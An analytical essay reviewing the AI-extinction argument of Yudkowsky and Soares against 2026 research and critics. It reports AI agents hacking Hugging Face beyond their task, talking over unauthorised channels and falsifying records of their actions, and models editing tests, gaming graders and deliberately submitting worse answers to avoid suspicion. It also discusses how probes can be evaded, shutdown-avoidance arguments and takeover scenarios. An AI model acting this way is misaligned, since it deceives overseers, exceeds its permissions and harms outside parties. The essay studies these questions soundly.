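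This matters for the book because Yudkowsky and Soares needed a reason to expect that a mixed set of habits would turn into aims that an AI keeps across situations. Variety in training is a better reason than the one they gave, and AI companies have strong incentives to make training more varied. But "find out what the user really wants and do it" is also a strategy that works everywhere, and the mathematics does not inherently favour pleasing the grader over pleasing the user. Pleasing the grader works better only where its scores differ from what people want. Developers partly control how often that happens, so the outcome looks less fixed than the book suggests.

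### Bad habits and good habits both generalise

In 2025 Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model discovers how to get high scores in unintended ways. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic took a model through ordinary pretraining and then reinforcement learning on the kind of coding tasks it uses for its real products. Models that learned to reward hack went on to misbehave in settings that had nothing to do with coding. Golechha and colleagues reported some of the same effect outside a company's own training system and released their code.

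Højmark and colleagues found a related pattern in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests they were supposed to pass. The average gap in the grader's favour on short tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models had apparently picked up a broader inclination to satisfy graders. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood's impression that it had internalised its training more.

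Developers have a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means defying them. This reduces the wider misbehaviour, though models trained this way can still generalise badly. That it works at all is odd if an AI's goals are alien, because the same act apparently affects a model differently depending on whether it had permission, as one might expect of a person.

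Good behaviour may generalise beyond the situations used in training, as cheating may. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and similar traits. The models then improved on a broad range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this without access to OpenAI's data. They gave the small open model GPT-OSS-20B 100 rounds of training, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The model improved in subject areas left out of the training, did better on alignment tests, and was harder to lead into bad behaviour by asking it to play a malicious character. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

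This is some of the best evidence against the book's pessimism, since it suggests that developers can train for good character fairly directly and that the improvement extends beyond what they trained for. But the evidence comes from tests that score behaviour, and a reward-seeker that knew what the tests measured would also improve on them. Nobody appears to have run the fake-documents experiment on a model with this training. That experiment would show whether the model stays honest when it believes the grader no longer rewards honesty.

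All of this leaves open whether anyone can predict how a particular course of training will turn out. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence. They tried more than 100 sequences and observed the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, where features that stood out strongly influenced the agents' behaviour. One would hope to find this kind of regularity if training shapes goals in predictable ways, but these agents are much simpler than a language model.

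### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability rather than goals, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

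In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 agents had begun to communicate without permission and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many agents had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check how agents obtained their answers, so several days of hacking did not improve their results.

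In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active in the discussion while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. One noted that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and went on, "Yet goal solution." At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

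Yudkowsky and Soares have long said that knowing what is right differs from caring about it, and the incident illustrates the difference well. It also fits the theory of how traits spread. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more frequent as the run went on, and training had rewarded some of the cheating.

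The agents' aims are harder to match to the book. They wanted to pass a test, which is a familiar motive. Some also risked their own tasks to gather information that would help the others, which a pure reward-seeker would not do. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some of these agents had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or had already spoiled their own chances. Still, the agents, though extremely persistent, readily took up whatever project the group was pursuing. That resembles the context-dependent tangle that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in the models of 2025 more than it resembles a fixed alien purpose.

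At least one agent refused, and a reader in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for its name so that people could honour and remember it. One refusal among hundreds of participants is little credit to the models' training, but it does show that agents with the same training could decide differently.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. One of its teams had noticed an agent using an unauthorised channel in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

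The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents during training, where the behaviour probably originated.

Gioino reports that Soares drew hope from the incident. His hope is about how people respond, since a near miss is useful if it changes what governments and companies do while the systems are still weak enough to stop. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since isolated the model's weights, delayed some of its largest training runs and promised stricter alignment requirements, partly with its forthcoming Astra model in mind. In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face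 attack surprised me*, Cotra is less comfortable, describing the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

### Are newer models better behaved?

If alignment were as hard as the book says, one might expect models to become harder to control as they become more capable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that the opposite has happened, with OpenAI's models becoming much easier to control and more willing to follow instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The company achieved this by releasing models, watching what went wrong and fixing it, without a grand solution to alignment. Millions of people use chatbots every day in situations that training never covered, and very few of them encounter sinister behaviour.

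This is plainly true in conversation, and it is a meaningful improvement, since an early language model could not be relied on to answer a question at all. But a model that is obedient in conversation may still be dishonest on difficult tasks, and the 2026 record on honesty is worse. Højmark and colleagues note that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release, it detected a higher rate of cheating on one of its standard set-ups than for any other public model it had evaluated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

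Anthropic's assessments of its own models, which Højmark and colleagues also review, contain several findings of this kind:

- Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader that the model had not put into words.
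- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers on one task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations of environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

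The company disclosed these problems itself, and its findings show that developers can detect some motives without relying on what a model writes. An optimist could fairly add that the other 95% of episodes showed no such signs, and that early training versions are not the finished product. Rates of cheating are also hard to compare between generations of models. Newer models attempt harder tasks, which offer more opportunity and more reason to cheat, and investigators have become better at catching them. METR's figure is a rate of detected cheating, so some of the increase could come from better detection or from a model that is worse at hiding it.

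Current models seem to behave better in conversation than on long technical tasks. Companies have trained chatbots heavily on conversation, where people notice bad behaviour and complain. On long technical tasks, an automatic score often replaces a person's judgement, and that is where models cheat. The extinction forecast concerns systems that act on their own for long periods, so behaviour on long tasks is more relevant to it. A steady fall in cheating on these tasks, in models that did not know researchers were watching, would be stronger evidence for the optimists than politeness in conversation.

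### Can anyone test the thesis?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think the book does not allow evidence to count against it, which is a more basic complaint than that the evidence is against it. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the systems that come before a superintelligence, not for a demonstration of an unfriendly one, which would be unreasonable. If the theory predicts nothing about those earlier systems, they argue, nobody can show that it is wrong.

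Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of incident that a theory of "alien drives" would predict, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users and Grok's antisemitic outburst. Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, so a theory of "human drives" explains the list better. They are right that nothing on it looks especially alien. But people do nearly everything, good and bad, so a theory of human drives is also hard to refute.

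Yudkowsky and Soares call current language models "noisy sources of evidence", because these systems learned to imitate people and were then rewarded in training for seeming friendly. On their view, the models would seem friendly whatever their underlying motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make a coworker who brings in homemade cookies a suspected poisoner. Many motives could lead someone to share food, they argue, but we do not take the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence of malice.

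Suppose that a model with good goals behaves well 99% of the time and a model with bad goals, after the same training, behaves well 95% of the time. Seeing a model behave well once barely favours good goals, by 0.99 to 0.95, while seeing it behave badly once favours bad goals by 5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore justified in giving more weight to a scandal than to a pleasant conversation. But a hundred independent instances of good behaviour would favour good goals by about 60 to 1, and people have seen vastly more than a hundred.

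The dispute depends on whether the instances of good behaviour are independent, and mostly they are not. A million polite conversations are close to one observation repeated, since the same training produced all of them in much the same circumstances. Good behaviour would be much stronger evidence in a really new situation where the model had something to gain by behaving badly and no reason to think that anyone would check. The comparison with the colleague fails for a similar reason. We trust a colleague who brings cookies partly because we know a lot about human beings and because nobody spent months rewarding that colleague for seeming generous.

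This defence also weakens some of the book's evidence. If ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of a model's goals because training produced it, then bad behaviour that training produced is also weak evidence of alien drives. Flattery is an obvious example, since people rewarded it. The incidents that best support Yudkowsky and Soares are those in which a model did something its developers had tried to prevent, even though it had predicted that they would object.

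One commenter on the essay, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the worst behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence today proves little. This is possible, which makes the complaint about testability partly right. Observing a model that is too weak to overpower people cannot show directly what it would do if it could. No safe experiment can test the claim that everyone dies, or the belief of Barnett and colleagues that release-and-repair will keep working at every level of ability. They base that belief on a record that ends with today's models.

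The earlier steps of the argument are easier to test, and it is too strong to say that they predict nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on longer and harder tasks to produce aims that an AI carries from one situation to another. They should become more confident if models that have completed their safety training still pursue the same unintended aim in unrelated settings, especially if no grader rewards it. The persistence of the agents in July is limited evidence of this, but the way they adopted one another's projects is not. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if researchers learn to predict a model's aims from its training plan, because they argue in the book that this is practically impossible.

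The most awkward finding for the critics would be a fault that returns in a new form each time a company trains it away. They would have good reason to feel vindicated if later versions of a leading model passed the test that o3 failed, keeping their promises regardless of what they believed about the grader, and also did so on tasks lasting days.

Better investigations of real incidents would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR said outside researchers would need to do to find the causes of the Hugging Face attack. They would have to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR would also like them to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The attack would look like an engineering mistake if removing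 one badly scored set of tasks stopped the behaviour, but it would be much harder to blame on a particular mistake if the behaviour came back whatever they removed.

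## Why the authors say alignment must work the first time

Better investigations would tell developers more about the models they already have. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", that developers must align a superintelligence before anyone can fully test whether the alignment works, because humanity would not survive failing that test. In chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", they assess the methods AI companies hope to use. *Resources for Chapter 10* defines alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, which is a less demanding goal than giving a machine every human value.

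### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where an AI, or several AIs together, could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can experiment safely only before that point, on AIs that cannot take over and, if they reason correctly, know they cannot. An AI after that point has an option that no earlier AI had, and nobody has seen how an AI behaves when it has that option.

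The authors compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good conduct there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion.

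Running more tests does not help if they all differ from the situations that matter. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests) lets its developers be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. But the rule applies only if future situations resemble the tests, and a model that behaves well only because it could not get away with misbehaving would also pass all 3,000.

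Developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over, and train it not to use that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on AIs gullible enough to believe it, and that an AI told it has a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built a weapon. Developers could also try to read an AI's internal state and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. They would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and the first real test of that theory would come when everyone's life depended on it. By then, the theory might have to apply to a successor that the AI had designed.

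Yudkowsky's essay stresses that people can learn beforehand and still get only one try. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get only one attempt at the company before the money runs out. France began building the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and France could not go back and build the forts somewhere better. Yudkowsky tells people who want several superintelligences to police one another that humanity would get only one attempt at that scheme too.

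This much is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how likely the attempt is to fail. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* pointed out that a war is a single try for both sides, and that Germany's plan for 1940 worked. To conclude that failure is almost certain, the authors also have to show that the problem is very hard and that humanity is badly prepared for it.

### Probes, reactors and hostile software

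Chapter 10 argues that alignment is hard by comparing it with three kinds of engineering. One is building space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. Yudkowsky's essay describes the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when NASA sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. NASA had planned for mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. An AI that resists retraining would similarly leave its developers unable to correct their mistakes.

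Probes also show the limits of testing on Earth. NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew all the relevant physics, but no test chamber would have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

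The comparison makes AI look too easy, because a valve does not search for ways to leak and nobody has laws of AI thought comparable to the laws of physics. But it also leaves out some advantages AI developers have. Until an AI can resist, they can pause, copy, inspect and retrain it as often as they like, and each model usually has a lot in common with the one before. Engineers with a good theory can also get things right the first time, as NASA did when Viking 1 landed safely on the agency's first attempt at a Mars landing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this occasionally happens, but object that AI developers have no such theory.

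Nuclear reactors illustrate speed and narrow margins. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. Most of these "prompt" neutrons appear at once, but about 0.65% of neutrons come seconds later, and operators can control a reactor because its chain reaction depends on the late ones. If the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing by themselves, operators lose that control. If each generation of neutrons is then 0.5% larger than the last and takes a thousandth of a second, the power grows about 150-fold in one second (1.005 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). A small change in the reactor can therefore turn a manageable rise in power into one that is over before people can react.

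Nobody has measured a critical value of this kind for AI, or shown that one exists. If AIs improve AI, each round will still take experiments and computer time, so it will probably last days or weeks rather than milliseconds. Humanity can also survive a reactor accident. After Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same design. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had worked out beforehand how the design could explode under the conditions that later occurred. The manuals told operators to stay away from those conditions, but the control room did not display the number they needed to watch. If that is right, part of the problem was that the operators lacked information that already existed.

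The comparison with computer security adds an intelligent opponent. Suppose one input in a billion unlocks a program. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an attacker could find it directly by studying the code. Safeguards around a hostile superintelligence would have to withstand an attacker more capable than the people who designed them. But this applies only if the AI is hostile, which alignment is supposed to prevent. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said he does not want AIs that wish to do harm and are coerced into behaving. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against relying on containment, but it is less informative about how hard it is to produce an AI that has no wish to escape.

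In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that historical comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The supplement points out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. The comparisons establish that several things that make engineering hard could all be present in AI at once, but not how severe each would be.

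### Training on feedback

Chapter 11 compares today's AI research to alchemy. Alchemists had many observations and working recipes, but they could not say why a recipe worked or which new one would. Yudkowsky suggests nineteenth-century metallurgy as a more polite comparison.

The main way to make a model behave well is reinforcement learning on judgements from people or from another AI that follows written principles. The authors' basic objection is still that the score does not determine which goal the model learns. Feedback also depends on a judge who can recognise good work. If a model writes millions of lines of code that no person can follow, people may reward code that only looks right.

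This kind of training can make some behaviour very reliable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes that a chatbot will answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time, but chatbots have treated suicidal users quite inconsistently. Both before and after reading the book, the reviewer was uncertain whether anyone could shape what an AI wants well enough for people to survive.

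In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, said he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, according to *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel's (2026) summary of their podcast interview. But he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His doubt is striking because he has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how much experiments can teach. His view is still some way from the book's position, because several methods with modest odds may do better together.

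### Reading a network's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is representing from the activity inside it. If they could read its goals, they would not have to infer them from behaviour. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field, starts with the linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes text about cats, and average the results. In a network with only three neurons, the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35), which they treat as the "cat direction". They then measure how closely new activity points the same way:

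similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores about 0.99, so the model is probably thinking about cats. Activity of (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores about 0.04. Real models have many thousands of these numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Anthropic built a probe of this kind to detect a model's awareness that it is being tested. The probe detected signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview between 8% and 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed the representation of this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but the change had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The researchers could not tell how much of the awareness they had removed.

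A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hoped that each number would stand for one concept. The tool caused great excitement in 2023, but by 2025 different teams were getting different lists from the same model, and a number that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely awe-inspiring text. Newer tools have revived the field. One is an AI trained to describe another model's activity in plain English. Another, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity is making the model more likely to say. If someone asks for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the lens shows "France", although that word is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replace "France" with "China" inside the model, it answers with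 China's currency instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly praised interpretability researchers but, according to Kraus, they object that a tool for finding faults in an AI does not also repair them. Alexander's examples support this. When Anthropic blocked the features in Mythos that represented security risks, the model behaved more aggressively, apparently because it had been using those features in thoughts such as "this is a risk, so I shouldn't do it". If developers penalise a model in training whenever a probe detects a bad thought, gradient descent may move the thought to a part of the model that the probe doesn't monitor.

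But developers can stop using a model without repairing it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability tools, because they could catch a model going wrong while people can still act, which would make the failure recoverable. This answers the single-attempt argument if the tools work on a model capable of evading them and if a company will shelve a valuable product because of what they find. In late 2026 the tools could catch some bad motives, but they could not prove that a model had none.

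### Handing the problem to AIs

AI companies also hope that AIs will do much of the alignment research. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review, describes the book's response to two versions of this plan: a weak one, in which AIs help people understand whether another AI is aligned, and a strong one, in which AIs do all the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both. They accept that AIs could help with interpretability, but argue that seeing a fault does not fix it. They think an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They also doubt that people could tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

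Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on a small part of this plan. It used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training something smarter than themselves. The researchers measured success as a share of the gap between the two models:

share recovered = (score reached − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

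If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect training, a score of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

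Their best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best did well in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, although this was a simple trial of a single idea. The agents also tried to game the experiment. On the mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

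An AI that cannot take over the world can evidently do useful alignment research, at least where a formula can score the work. This weakens the claim that any helpful AI would be too dangerous to use. But Anthropic chose the problem because it had a clear score, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic also suggests that the main difficulty may shift from coming up with ideas to checking them. That fits the authors' other objection, that a bad proposal people cannot recognise as bad is worse than none, especially if the AI that wrote it has reasons to mislead them.

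Christiano's hope still depends on AIs finding the solution during an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AIs rapidly improve AI. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) complains that the book does not answer the most thoughtful versions of this plan, but acknowledges that hardly any of them had been published. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from AIs that may be untrustworthy. After some thought, one of his readers considered the plan "only moderately crazy", though they described it as going from alchemy to a first-attempt moon landing in about three years.

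### Impossible, unknown or too late

Yudkowsky and Soares think a friendly superintelligence is possible in principle, but that alignment is not achievable with current methods. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to design a contagious virus that safely stops ageing. A good engineer would refuse because science does not yet have an adequate theory of what such a virus would look like, though one might still be biologically possible.

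The authors most directly defend the claim that nobody now knows how to make alignment work the first time. Kraus quotes their verdict that the challenge is not surmountable with anything like humanity's "current level of knowledge and skill". The evidence as of late 2026 largely supports them, since even Christiano, who is much more hopeful, does not claim that a reliable method exists.

Today's ignorance, however, would be fatal only if someone built a superintelligence today. The October forecast also depends on the prediction that the knowledge will still be missing when the first AI able to take over arrives. Shlegeris thinks the book conflates these claims. He has a lot of sympathy for the statement that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with techniques like today's. But by the time somebody can build one, researchers may have worked for years with powerful AIs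 and seen many of them misbehave. The conclusion that everyone will die regardless assumes that this experience won't make enough difference. Shlegeris says the book barely discusses that assumption, and he rejects it.

The claim that developers will not learn how to align a superintelligence in time is more plausible if superintelligence arrives soon. If it arrives in two years, they will probably be using methods close to those of 2026. If it arrives in nine, they will have had much longer to learn and will have much better AI assistants. Soares's forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and whether alignment will fail are therefore connected. His overall forecast also requires a weaker claim than the book's title, because better-than-even odds of extinction over ten years leave room for a fair chance that alignment succeeds.

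### If progress is gradual

The most important objection to the single-attempt argument is that AI improves in steps. Developers fix the flaws they find in this year's models, then use the repaired models to test and train the next. If each step is small, the first AI that could take over will be only slightly more capable than one developers have already studied at length, and they can use its predecessors to help monitor it. Clara Collier concludes in her *Asterisk* review that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, humanity has more than one chance.

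Several researchers had made similar points in earlier exchanges with Yudkowsky, which readers collected in the discussion of his essay. Christiano expected to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith argued that people might catch an AI in a failed attempt to take over and learn from the attempt. The clumsy cover-ups by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are the sort of early failure Marks described.

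Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too powerful to stop. The extinction story in the middle of the book contains a leap, when a company suddenly runs its AI on a far larger scale and the AI begins to plot. Alexander found that leap unrealistic. Shlegeris's complaint is milder. He thinks engineers would probably increase the scale in stages for practical reasons, but he doubts this would save a careless company.

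Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answers Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agrees that slow progress helps and that people should learn what they can from weak AIs, and he denies that Yudkowsky considers such work irrelevant. But Harms thinks this work is not enough. He compares a superintelligence to a killer asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Humanity already has spacecraft and relevant experience, but if the one mission fails, everyone dies. People would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would not gain experience with an AI that can succeed. Harms also says the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and that the AI in the book's story cannot improve itself much until people have already lost.

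Gradual progress can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of whatever it values if it cooperates, 100 if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It will try once its chance of success exceeds 10%. If five successive generations have chances of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, all five cooperate, and their developers conclude that the training works. The sixth has a 12% chance, so it tries to take over.

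This example supports the authors, but it also shows why gradual progress could save people. The sixth AI fails 88% of the time, and its failure is the warning Carlsmith hopes for. But if the AI has more to gain by waiting, and expects 95 units from cooperating, it will behave perfectly until its chance of success exceeds 95%, and then it will almost certainly win. So a smooth rise in ability does not guarantee a warning, although an AI that is impatient or has little to lose will probably give itself away early.

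### The size of the gap

Both sides agree that people can learn from weak AIs and that some test will be the last safe one. They disagree about how much the first dangerous system will differ from the systems in that test. Harms says that alignment work done on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday, and the question is how much of it will still apply.

Suppose developers have five methods that work on every AI they can test, and each has a two-in-three chance of still working on the first AI that could take over. The chance of success is about 13% if all five have to work and above 99% if any one is enough. These figures assume that the methods fail independently, but a superintelligence that understood all five might defeat them together, and then having several would add very little. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics have shown whether many separate things must go right, as he tends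 to describe the problem, or whether one layer of protection can make up for another's failure, as they tend to describe it.

How long people have with near-human AIs also matters. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* thought that three years of working with such AIs, before they became obviously superintelligent, would make the risk of a takeover much more complicated to judge. An intelligence explosion could shrink that period to months. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the two agreed this was not a huge difference and that civilisation needs a plan either way. The Argument's reviewer thinks the weakest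 part of the book is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

Soares told Bateman that intelligence sometimes has threshold effects, since chimpanzee and human brains are very similar but humans can do far more. He said nobody knows how close AI is to such a threshold, or whether one exists. Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble current models, and the uncertainty makes him more worried. That uncertainty is a good reason not to build such an AI yet. But someone this unsure about the gap between current models and the first dangerous AI cannot also be nearly certain that every alignment method will fail to cross it. One response to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was that the risk of an AI takeover is high, but not extremely high. On the single-attempt argument alone, that position is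 more defensible than near-certainty.

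## How alien goals would lead to extinction

In chapters 5 and 6 of the book, "Its Favorite Things" and "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with alien goals would take power from people, who would not survive what it did next. Strange goals alone don't make an AI dangerous, since a chess program pursues only winning and has never hurt anyone.

### Why different goals call for the same means

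Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Suppose one AI wants to find large prime numbers and another wants upbeat replies. Each could run for 50 years, but every year there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off, so on average it will work for about 10 years. If it could remove that risk, it would work for all 50 years and get about five times as many primes or replies. The calculation is the same whatever the AI is collecting. Money and computers also help with nearly any project. The AI also has a reason to protect its goal, because if it lets people replace its interest in primes, it will find fewer of them.

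The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the idea in 2012. He inferred that because these means are useful for so many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who pursue money or influence stop far short of trying to rule the world. An AI that took a little more computer time than its developers allowed would fit Bostrom's claim without endangering anyone.

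The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a real, small-scale example. They broke rules to get information they thought they needed, but their goal was only to pass a test.

Thorstad also asks how badly wrong an AI's goals would have to be for it to overthrow humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over for that reason. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of taking power from people, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighed that harm. Thorstad doubts that training will go this wrong, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for the right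 reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence, since many of the agents in July recognised that their attack was unethical and joined in anyway. But Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence alone does not show that an AI would take over, because it describes what an AI would do if nothing else it cared about stood in the way. This step of the book's argument is therefore open to all the doubts about whether training produces alien goals.

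### Attempts at a proof

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on the 2021 work of Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Being off is the best outcome in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

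Thorstad answers by imagining Dreamland, a place that an agent can never leave and that offers many harmless activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 activities and there are three outcomes elsewhere, the same method makes Dreamland the best choice in 97% of cases. If the method is sound, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if a sensible agent would regard those activities as much the same, we can predict little about its choice from the number of outcomes. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. Counting arguments about an AI's possible goals have the same weakness, because training does not pick goals at random.

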